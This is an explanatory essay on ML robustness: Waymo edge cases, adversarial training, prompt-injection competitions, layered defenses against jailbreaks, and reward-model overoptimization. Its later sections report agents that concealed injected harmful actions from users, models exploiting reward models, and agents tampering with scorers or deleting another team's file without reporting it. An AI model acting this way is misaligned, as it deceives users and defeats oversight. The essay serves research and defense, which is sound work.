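The fix did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The case supports the doubts about human-level robustness in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, because the mistake came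 from the person who was supposed to catch the car's mistakes.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the fix had worked. In its opening statement, NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, put the number of vehicles at 2,895 and described 19 violations recorded by schools in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a car set off while a student was crossing the street. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

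Incidents continued after the fix, so it was incomplete. The share that came after it is not evidence that the cars got worse, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix. School buses are common, so this case is less extreme than those the paper was about. The combination of a stopped bus, active signals and a car that calculated it was in the way was unusual.

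On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

The difficulty came from the number of requests. Waymo (2026) stated in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

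Suppose remote workers can answer 1,200 requests an hour from a fleet of cars. If the cars send 1,500 an hour, a backlog grows by 300 requests every hour, and after one hour a new request waits 15 minutes. The fleet can stop working even if each car is handling its intersection as designed.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car needed outside help to proceed. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautioned that factors such as ordinary traffic and congestion from the power cut caused some of the stops. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a city hearing refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops as cars. The summary also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that at least three cars obstructed emergency services. One ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes.

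Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service earlier. The distinction helps in deciding what to fix, but passengers and ambulance crews depend on the whole service, including remote staff. The power cut also resembles the Flash Crash in that stopped cars added to congestion, which can cause more stops. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power.

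In April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company responded by keeping its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. The car had detected the danger but still chose the wrong action, so better recognition alone would not have solved the problem.

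The same spring, Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. Six drove past closure signs in Phoenix on two days in April, and seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars may have failed to recognize the zones or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. All its driverless vehicles had updated software by 29 June.

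Waymo recorded eight more similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, none with a collision or injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways from 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The department also cited a car that had tried to pass highway patrol officers while they were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too.

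Waymo's overall safety record is the best evidence against the 2021 claim. The company reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 82% reduction corresponds to 841 fewer crashes, which implies roughly 185 instead of about 1,025. If this is right, a system can fail in some rare situations and still be much safer than people on average.

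But these figures are weak evidence about the long tail. The recalled behaviors near school buses and in closed lanes had led to no reported collisions, so they barely affect a crash rate. Waymo can also keep its cars out of situations they can't yet handle, as it did with floods and freeways. This is sensible, but it means the record partly reflects a choice of easier conditions. Some serious cases also have little to do with rare events and involve hazards that every driver is taught to expect. For example, NHTSA (2026) is investigating a collision in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries.

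The claim that large amounts of driving data leave rare road situations unsolved therefore still holds, although it no longer implies that driverless cars are unsafe overall. The evidence concerns complete systems, which also rely on detailed maps and remote workers, so it can't show how many of the remaining failures more data would fix. Those failures will become more frequent as the fleet drives more miles, unless Waymo fixes them. An earlier analysis by Waymo (2026) covered 220 million miles to the end of March, so the fleet added about 50 million miles in the next three months. At that pace, the fleet encounters a one-in-a-million-miles situation about four times a week.

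## Deliberate attacks

Adversarial robustness, the second robustness problem in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, concerns attackers who try to make a system fail. Waymo's cars meet one-in-a-million situations only by chance, but an attacker can search for an input that causes a failure and then use it repeatedly. A fault that random testing would almost never reveal can therefore cause most of the failures. The paper's first examples are neural networks that detect intruders or malware. Intruders and malware authors have a strong reason to study these detectors, and a detector they can fool is of little use.

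### Training against the worst case

Before 2021 most researchers worked on one simple version of the problem, in which an attacker makes tiny changes to a photograph so that an image classifier mislabels it. The standard defense is adversarial training, in which engineers train the network on the most damaging slight changes they can find. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave the method its usual mathematical form in 2017:

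min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, y | A photograph and its correct label |
| θ | The network's weights |
| f(x + δ; θ) | The network's output for the changed photograph |
| δ | The change that the attacker adds to the photograph |
| ‖δ‖ₚ | The size of the change, measured by a rule that depends on p |
| ε | The largest size the attacker may use |
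| L | The loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label |
| E | The average over all the photographs the network might receive |

In the formula, "max" is the highest loss that any allowed change to a photograph can cause. E averages these losses across photographs, and "min" means choosing the weights that make the average as low as possible.

With p = ∞, the size of a change is the largest change to any single color value, and a common limit is 8/255. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so the attacker can move every value by up to 8, or about 3% of the range. With p = 2, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make large changes to a few values or small changes to many.

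A very simple classifier shows why such small changes do damage. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 color values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the classifier multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and labels the picture "cat" if the total is above zero. If random noise moves every value up or down by 8/255, most of the effects cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.017. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one moves the total by 0.96, about 55 times as far. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker can likewise make thousands of tiny changes that all push the output the same way.

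Adversarial training alternates between the two halves of the formula. For each batch of photographs, the algorithm first adjusts δ over several steps to raise the loss, keeping the weights fixed. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss, keeping δ fixed. If the first half has ten steps, each update takes about eleven times as much computing as an ordinary one. The resulting network is also usually somewhat less accurate on unaltered photographs.

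The search for δ finds a damaging change but does not prove that it is the worst one. Tests of a finished network have the same limitation, so a weak attack can make a poor defense look strong.

### Attackers that the formula leaves out

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, may change and may try. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that research had concentrated on one threat model. They accepted that simplified problems help drive progress, but warned against focusing too heavily on any one of them.

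Many attackers don't need to keep their changes small. A malware author needs only to get a working file past the detector, whether or not it closely resembles a harmless program. Someone uploading a copyrighted picture can rotate it as well as alter its pixels. The size limit even rules out some changes that people would hardly notice. For example, shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can change many color values by far more than 8/255.

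Keeping δ small is an easy way to make sure that the correct label stays the same. If an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, "dog" would be the correct answer and the attack would not reveal an error. Researchers who drop the limit need another way to check that the label hasn't changed. With malware, they can run the file and see whether it still does harm, but with a heavily distorted picture they may have to ask people what it shows.

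Engineers also can't know every kind of attack in advance. A network trained against small pixel changes may still fail when an attacker does something else, such as warping the picture. Hendrycks, Steinhardt and others had already worked on this problem in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which scores defenses on kinds of attack that were not used in training. A later version of the paper found that the usual robustness scores did not capture how well a network coped with unforeseen attacks. ImageNet-C follows the same reasoning, since networks must not be trained on the distortions used in its test.

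The formula also overstates what some attackers can do, because the search for δ requires a copy of the network. Many real attackers can only send inputs to a system and look at the outputs. For example, someone posting forbidden material to a website learns only whether the filter blocked it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* suggests that it may be practical to defend a private system against attackers who get few queries or none. The operator can limit the number of attempts and watch for long runs of nearly identical inputs. But someone with 100 accounts can make 2,000 attempts under a limit of 20 per account, and the operator can't use this defense for a model whose weights anyone can download.

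The attacker may be a model in training rather than a person. The model learns to raise its score from a reward model, a second model that predicts human approval, and it can find outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

### The defenses that the paper proposed

A driverless car has several cameras, so it can treat disagreement between them as a warning. To go undetected, a sticker that makes one camera misread a sign must fool the others too, at the same moment and from different angles. The check works best when the sensors differ in kind. If every camera feeds the same network, one sticker may well fool them all.

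Most defenses in 2021 were static, so an attacker could study a fixed system and reuse whatever worked. A defense that keeps changing while in use, such as a malware detector that learns from suspicious files, makes old attacks outdated. But it is also vulnerable to poisoning, as in the spam filter example, because an attacker may supply some of the files.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also calls for more and better training data. Adversarial training generally takes more examples than ordinary training because the network has to be right about every slightly changed version of a photograph as well as the original. The paper suggests simulating new data, altering or repurposing existing data, and extracting more information from existing data.

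Their last major proposal was certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no attack within stated limits will succeed. One well-known method is randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Suppose that label wins a share q of the noisy copies, where q is more than half, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Then no change whose size, measured with p = 2, is below R can alter the result:

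R = σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

A share q of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(q) standard deviations above its middle. For q = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(q) is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the guarantee covers changes to the picture up to size R = 0.64. The guarantee is possible because a small change shifts the cloud of noisy copies only a little. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much.

The certificate holds against every attack of that size, including ones that nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot establish. But it does not show that the label is right. If the network labels a cat as a dog, the certificate only guarantees that changes smaller than R will not alter that label. Larger changes are not covered. Changing all 3,072 color values of a small picture by 8/255 produces a change of size 1.74, far above 0.64, and a rotation may produce an even larger one. Each picture has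 its own R, which is close to zero when the vote is close. Because the system estimates q from a limited number of noisy copies, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggested that work on attacks might help with rare accidents. A system that withstands the worst change in some set also withstands every other change in it, including those that happen by chance. But slightly altering the pixels in a photograph of a dry road does not produce a flooded one, so the benefit depends on studying a set of changes that includes events like floods.

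### Small changes remain an unsolved problem

Even the narrow problem of resisting small changes to an image has proved hard. RobustBench, a public leaderboard started in 2020, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under a standard set of small-change attacks, which makes it harder for a defense to score well only because its designers tested it weakly. A 2024 study by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues found that larger networks and more data improved robustness, but with slowing gains. It also found that some of the changed images confused people, so a perfect score is not a sensible goal.

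Carlini and three coauthors reached a similar verdict in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that robustness to small changes remains "largely unsolved" after a decade of work and that many tests of defenses still lack rigor. Carlini had by then moved from Google to Anthropic.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini and eight coauthors, gives reasons to keep working on adversarial robustness even if few real attackers would keep to the limit of 8/255. One is the danger from real attackers. Another is the gap between people and machines. Even where a network is more accurate than people on ordinary inputs, an attacker can often reduce its accuracy to that of random guessing, far below that of the least informed person. This suggests that the network reaches its answers in a very different way from people, which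 its accuracy on ordinary inputs would not reveal.

### How the problem moved to language models

The examples in the 2021 paper are mostly classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of answers. Research has since moved to large language models, which write text in reply to almost any input. One attack on these models is the jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to produce something it should refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions where a model will read them. The injection is indirect when the instructions are in outside material that the model handles for somebody else, such as a web page or an email.

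Indirect injection is particularly dangerous for agents, models that can use tools to act on a user's behalf. An agent that only summarizes email can be tricked into writing a bad summary. If it can also send email and move money, an attacker may be able to make it do both.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make a system do something it should refuse or avoid. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt, as two public competitions show.

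From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited the public to attack 22 leading models in 44 simulated workplaces, such as a shop or a medical office. Almost 2,000 people took part for prizes totaling $171,800. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), including Hendrycks, reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that more than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and that every model broke its rules in every kind of scenario. Automated judges decided most cases, and experts at government institutes heard appeals.

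| What the agent did wrong | Overall | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 17.1% | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Took a prohibited action | 15.9% | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produced prohibited content | 8.9% | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Adopted a forbidden objective | 7.0% | 7.0% | – |
| Any of these | 12.7% | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Attacks succeed nearly five times as often when they arrive in outside material, and nearly nine times as often for prohibited actions. This is probably because developers had spent years training models to be wary of users' requests, and much less time training them to be wary of the documents users provide.

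Zou and colleagues calculated the 12.7% overall rate by dividing successes by user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts. Single attempts succeeded less often, about 3.4% of the time (62,000 out of 1.8 million). The session rate is closer to the chance that someone who sits down to attack a model will succeed.

They then chose 4,700 of the strongest attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. One try per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten tries, most models failed in nearly all of them. These attacks had already worked on some model, so the test shows how an agent copes with someone with a good collection of proven attacks, not with an average attacker.

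### The second competition

Gray Swan ran another competition in late 2025, this time with only indirect injections. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 464 participants, 13 models and a $40,000 prize pool. After removing exact duplicates, they counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes. An attack usually succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and did not mention it in its final reply to the user. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent email, and a successful attack made it mark a message about a contract deadline as read without mentioning the message.

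Attacks succeeded at least once against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a successful attack on Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini in all 37. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents with specialized tools, such as those for shopping or health care, 3.1% against agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.5% against coding agents.

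Successful attacks on each model, including the most robust ones, rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. At a 0.5% success rate, an agent that received 1,000 hostile messages of this quality would obey about five of them.

Participants had some advantages over real attackers. They could read the whole conversation before writing the attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. In other ways, real attacks might be harder to resist, because participants could not adapt to the agent's responses over several turns, and a share of $40,000 is a small reward compared with access to a company's bank account.

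The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models and on two additional ones. Attacks that had worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked on Opus. This matters for the 2021 paper's goal of defending systems that an attacker can barely query, because an attacker can practice on a robust model elsewhere and then attack a weaker one with a good chance of success on the first try.

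Sixty-three nearly identical attacks from one participant worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers take this as a sign that models share a weakness in how they learn to follow instructions.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI security, helped plan the analysis of this second competition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same overall findings and adds that the differences between models can help organizations choose one for work that involves untrusted material. CAISI also stressed that tests have to keep changing, because real attackers adapt their methods to each new defense.

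The rate per attempt is 3.4% for the first competition and 3.2% for the second. This doesn't show that agents failed to improve in 2025, because the second competition used newer models, allowed only the type of attack that had done best in the first, and also required concealment.

### Results from 2026

Gray Swan now holds the competition regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform with $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

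Anthropic's newest models resist attacks much better than those of a year ago. The Decoder reported that in Gray Swan's test, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. Attackers never succeeded in 129 scenarios where Opus 5 worked in a web browser. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic called a newer model, Mythos 5.1, its most robust yet on an external test of indirect injection.

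Progress is uneven across the industry. OpenAI's robustness score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for the newer GPT-5.5, according to VentureBeat. Read as failure rates, that is a rise from 0.2% to 3.7%. In tests for *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, attackers took control of agents in 19.6% of runs on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano, so neither newer nor larger models were always safer.

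The *INFUSE* average depends on how attack success is judged. A language model judge gave 19.6%, while a simpler automatic check of the same runs gave 15.4%. That gap is larger than the differences between some models that buyers might compare.

Researchers who trained agents on a larger collection of injection attacks made them easier to hijack, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). This result complicates the 2021 call for more training data. A big collection may contain the same attack thousands of times in slightly different words. For example, removing exact duplicates would leave in the data all 63 attacks in the group from one participant.

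### Carlini's later assessment

The 2025 paper by Rando and colleagues first appeared under a milder title, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Its argument is easiest to follow from the formula for adversarial training, because most parts of that formula do not carry over to language models.

The formula needs a correct label y so that the loss L can measure how wrong the network is. But nobody has a formal definition of a harmful reply, and people without special training struggle to judge whether bomb instructions would work. The formula also needs a limit ε on the size of the change. For photographs, this limit keeps the right answer the same, but a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the user types, so there is no natural limit on the attacker's text. Finding the worst δ is also harder for text, because an algorithm can make a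 pixel slightly brighter and see whether the loss rises, but it can't change a word slightly in the same way. In early 2025, people still found better attacks than automated methods did.

Testing has become harder too. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and the judge makes mistakes. A defense with a filter that resembles the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same attacks the judge misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system.

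Rando and colleagues conclude that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress. They accept that newer models are harder to attack on average, but argue that the worst case had "barely improved", since a determined attacker could still get harmful output from most models.

The 2021 paper, which Carlini also helped write, urged researchers to look beyond small changes, while the 2025 paper recommends narrow, formally defined problems for researchers seeking scientific understanding. The two positions are compatible, because both papers treat simplified problems as a way to make progress, and the 2025 one still supports attacks on real products when the possible harm is clear and immediate. But the emphasis has changed. In 2021 the main danger seemed to be that researchers would spend too long on a toy problem. By 2025 they had moved on without solving it, to problems where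 they could hardly tell whether they were succeeding.

The paper discusses two replies to this. One is that researchers are finally working on the right problem, which is naturally messier than the small changes to pictures that stood in for real security. The other is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying pictures, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs and doesn't need the right answer for every input. The paper answers that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, which leaves the defender with no single output to block.

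Their point about automated attacks has weakened since. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* introduced a model that learned to attack other models through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses it to find weaknesses before release. One reason OpenAI gave is that its latest models had already saturated the usual robustness tests. This supports the complaint about evaluation, because a saturated test can't show whether the next model is better.

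### Whether layered defenses have raised the cost of attack

The most important disagreement is about how much protection is enough. Companies now surround a model with other safeguards, such as classifiers that inspect what goes in and comes out. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that these layers protect users, but they object that a complicated and secret system is hard for outsiders to test. Anthropic's published results, as VentureBeat reported them, allow a partial check because they give attack rates with the safeguards off and on:

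| Model and test | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, one attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The first row supports the case for layers. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 14 tries on average without the safeguards and about 48 with them. Each failed try also gives the company another chance to notice and block the account. In the second row, from VentureBeat's earlier report, an attacker with 200 tries was still more likely than not to succeed against the older model with its safeguards on.

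Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was also hijacked in 31.5% of attempts across 129 browser environments, while Opus 5 was never hijacked in the browser tests The Decoder described. The Opus 5 tests used Anthropic's own software, so safeguards may account for part of the difference. Either way, hijacking the models became much harder within a few months in 2026.

Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026 with a different type of layer. When a safeguard detects a request on a sensitive subject such as cyberattacks, a less capable model answers instead. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic estimated that this would happen in less than 5% of sessions and accepted that the safeguard would sometimes catch harmless requests. Ordinary users therefore sometimes get answers from the less capable model, and a stricter filter would make this happen more often.

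Someone soon got past this layer with a jailbreak serious enough to prompt US export controls. By 1 July Anthropic had brought the models back with a new classifier, which blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The layered system let the company repair the weakness within weeks without training a new model, but the 99% figure covers only one technique, which the company already knew about.

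In June, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reported hundreds of thousands of automated jailbreak attempts on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attempts, but the remaining weakness was larger than the overall rates suggested. If a model never fails on 95 topics and fails half the time on five others, its average failure rate across all 100 is 2.5%, but an attacker interested in one of those five will succeed half the time.

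In June 2026, Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, commented on a public challenge in which about 6,000 injection attempts had failed. Willison (2026) thought that training had made these attacks much harder, but he still advised against using an agent anywhere that an injection could cause irreversible damage. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures suggest with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about one in 2,000. This estimate applies only to attackers like those who took part, and a more skilled attacker could succeed more often.

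This is a reason to limit an agent's powers as well as to make it harder to manipulate. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that do the former and keep untrusted text from controlling the agent's actions. If an agent can prepare a payment but only its user can send it, a successful injection produces a false draft instead of a theft. The user still has to read the draft, though, and attackers in the second competition had shown that they could make an agent hide what it had done.

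## Where robustness overlaps with alignment and monitoring

The attackers in Gray Swan's competitions were people, but a language model in training can also exploit the mistakes of the reward model that scores its answers. For example, if the reward model scores long and confident answers too highly, training will steer the language model toward them, whether or not they are good.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* compares this process to the search for adversarial examples. In both, an algorithm searches for inputs that a fixed network gets wrong, though here it adjusts a language model instead of an image. The paper lists proxy gaming under alignment, but much of the remedy it proposes comes from robustness. It recommends making learned reward models adversarially robust and regularly testing them for loopholes.

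In the 2022 follow-up post, Hendrycks and his co-author give this argument as their first reason for studying adversarial robustness. They expect some AI systems will pursue goals set by others, for example by maximizing the score from a model of human values. If the errors in that model are hard enough to exploit, the easiest way to get a high score is to do what the score is meant to measure.

### The rise and fall of true reward

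*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a developer can optimize a model against a reward model before higher scores no longer correspond to better answers. Schulman also co-wrote the 2021 paper, and its acknowledgments name Gao and Hilton, but the 2022 paper does not cite it.

Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead and treated its score as the true reward. This model labeled which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers held out a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimized a language model against a smaller model's score and tracked the true reward.

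They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers, and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores of its answers.

To measure how far the optimized model had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when both models give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as the optimized model favors answers that the starting model would rarely give. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fit the true reward R:

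Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The logarithms are natural, and R is zero for the starting model. The constant α governs the early gains and β the later losses. Both can vary with the method and the reward model. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curves give:

| Distance d | R, best-of-n sampling | R, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
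| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | −0.98 | 1.36 |
| 4 | −4.00 | 1.23 |

True reward peaks at d = 1 for best-of-n sampling and at d ≈ 2.72 for reinforcement learning. At d = 2, best-of-n sampling has lost all its gains, although the score from the smaller reward model would still be rising. The table does not show which method is better, because reinforcement learning moves a model much further for the same gain.

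Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still fit.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose that each score is the true reward plus an unrelated random error, and that both follow bell curves. If a developer selects answers with high scores, the share of the gain that is real is

variance of true reward ÷ (variance of true reward + variance of error)

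If the error varies as much as the true reward, the true reward rises half as much as the score and never falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may have learned that longer is always better. Optimization then produces extremely long answers, past the point where extra length helps. The researchers had seen this in other experiments.

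This is a distribution shift, so the fall has as much in common with rare and extreme events as with deliberate attacks. The researchers thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that can. But an attack doesn't require strategy, since an algorithm that searches for the most damaging change to a photograph has none. The experiment therefore supports the 2021 claim that optimizing a score will find the scorer's errors, though it doesn't show how much worse the problem becomes when a model plans its attack.

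### Making reward models harder to exploit

The simplest protection is to limit how far the language model can move from its starting point, much as ε limits an attacker's changes to a photograph. Developers often subtract a distance penalty from the score. In the 2022 experiments, this penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It avoided some of the losses but did not increase the reward available at a given distance.

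Larger reward models had a smaller β, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a steady improvement in robustness. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion weights exploited the reward model no more than a 1.2-billion-weight model did. This is reassuring, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

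Developers can also collect fresh human judgments during training and build a new reward model from them. Under some simplifying assumptions, dividing the same distance into k stages, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the true reward. In the example above, four stages would add 1.88 to the peak of 1.36. The formula can't hold for every k, because the gain it predicts grows without limit as k increases. The method resembles the defenses that keep changing while in use, since a new reward model may lack the errors that training had begun to exploit.

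Another approach is to train several reward models and use the lowest score. If three models score an answer 9, 8 and 2, the answer gets a 2, so one model's mistake can't give a bad answer a high score. In a 2024 paper, Thomas Coste and colleagues found that this nearly eliminated the losses in best-of-n sampling and reduced them in reinforcement learning. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues had found that using several models reduces the problem without removing it, because the models share some errors.

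In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Alexander Bukharin and colleagues came closest to what the 2021 paper called for. They trained a model to write poor answers that a reward model scored highly, then added those answers to the reward model's training data. Language models trained against the improved reward model exploited it less. Adversarial training on photographs follows the same two steps.

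More human judgments help only slowly, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. With M comparisons and a limit K on the divergence, they found that the best possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the ceiling. Since log 1,000 is 6.9 and log 1,000,000 is 13.8, increasing the data from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the ceiling by about 41%, and only if the developer also lets the model move further. The researchers tested the formula by using a reward model with 70 billion weights to judge up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then training much smaller reward models on the results. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

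Their upper limit applies however the developer builds the reward model, but the proof assumes that judging one answer reveals nothing about the quality of any other. Real reward models do generalize between similar answers, so the proof does not rule out a better defense that gets past the limit without more data. The close fit is stronger evidence that data is a real constraint.

Training methods that adjust a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, run into the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as a substitute for true reward and found that the reinforcement learning curve fit well, although a quadratic curve in d fit about equally well. A correction to stop models from simply writing longer answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. These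 methods have no separate scorer to strengthen, so the defense has to be part of the language model's own training.

### Agents that cheat

Agents can exploit a reward model's preferences, and they can also use their tools to interfere with the test itself. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

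The rates below are averages over 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
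| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table mean little, but chance can't explain the gap between 4% and 50%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

Every agent faced the same scenarios, so the differences come from the agents. But an agent can fool a scorer only if the scorer has a weakness. Developers can therefore strengthen the scorer, which is a robustness problem, or train agents not to exploit it, which is an alignment problem.

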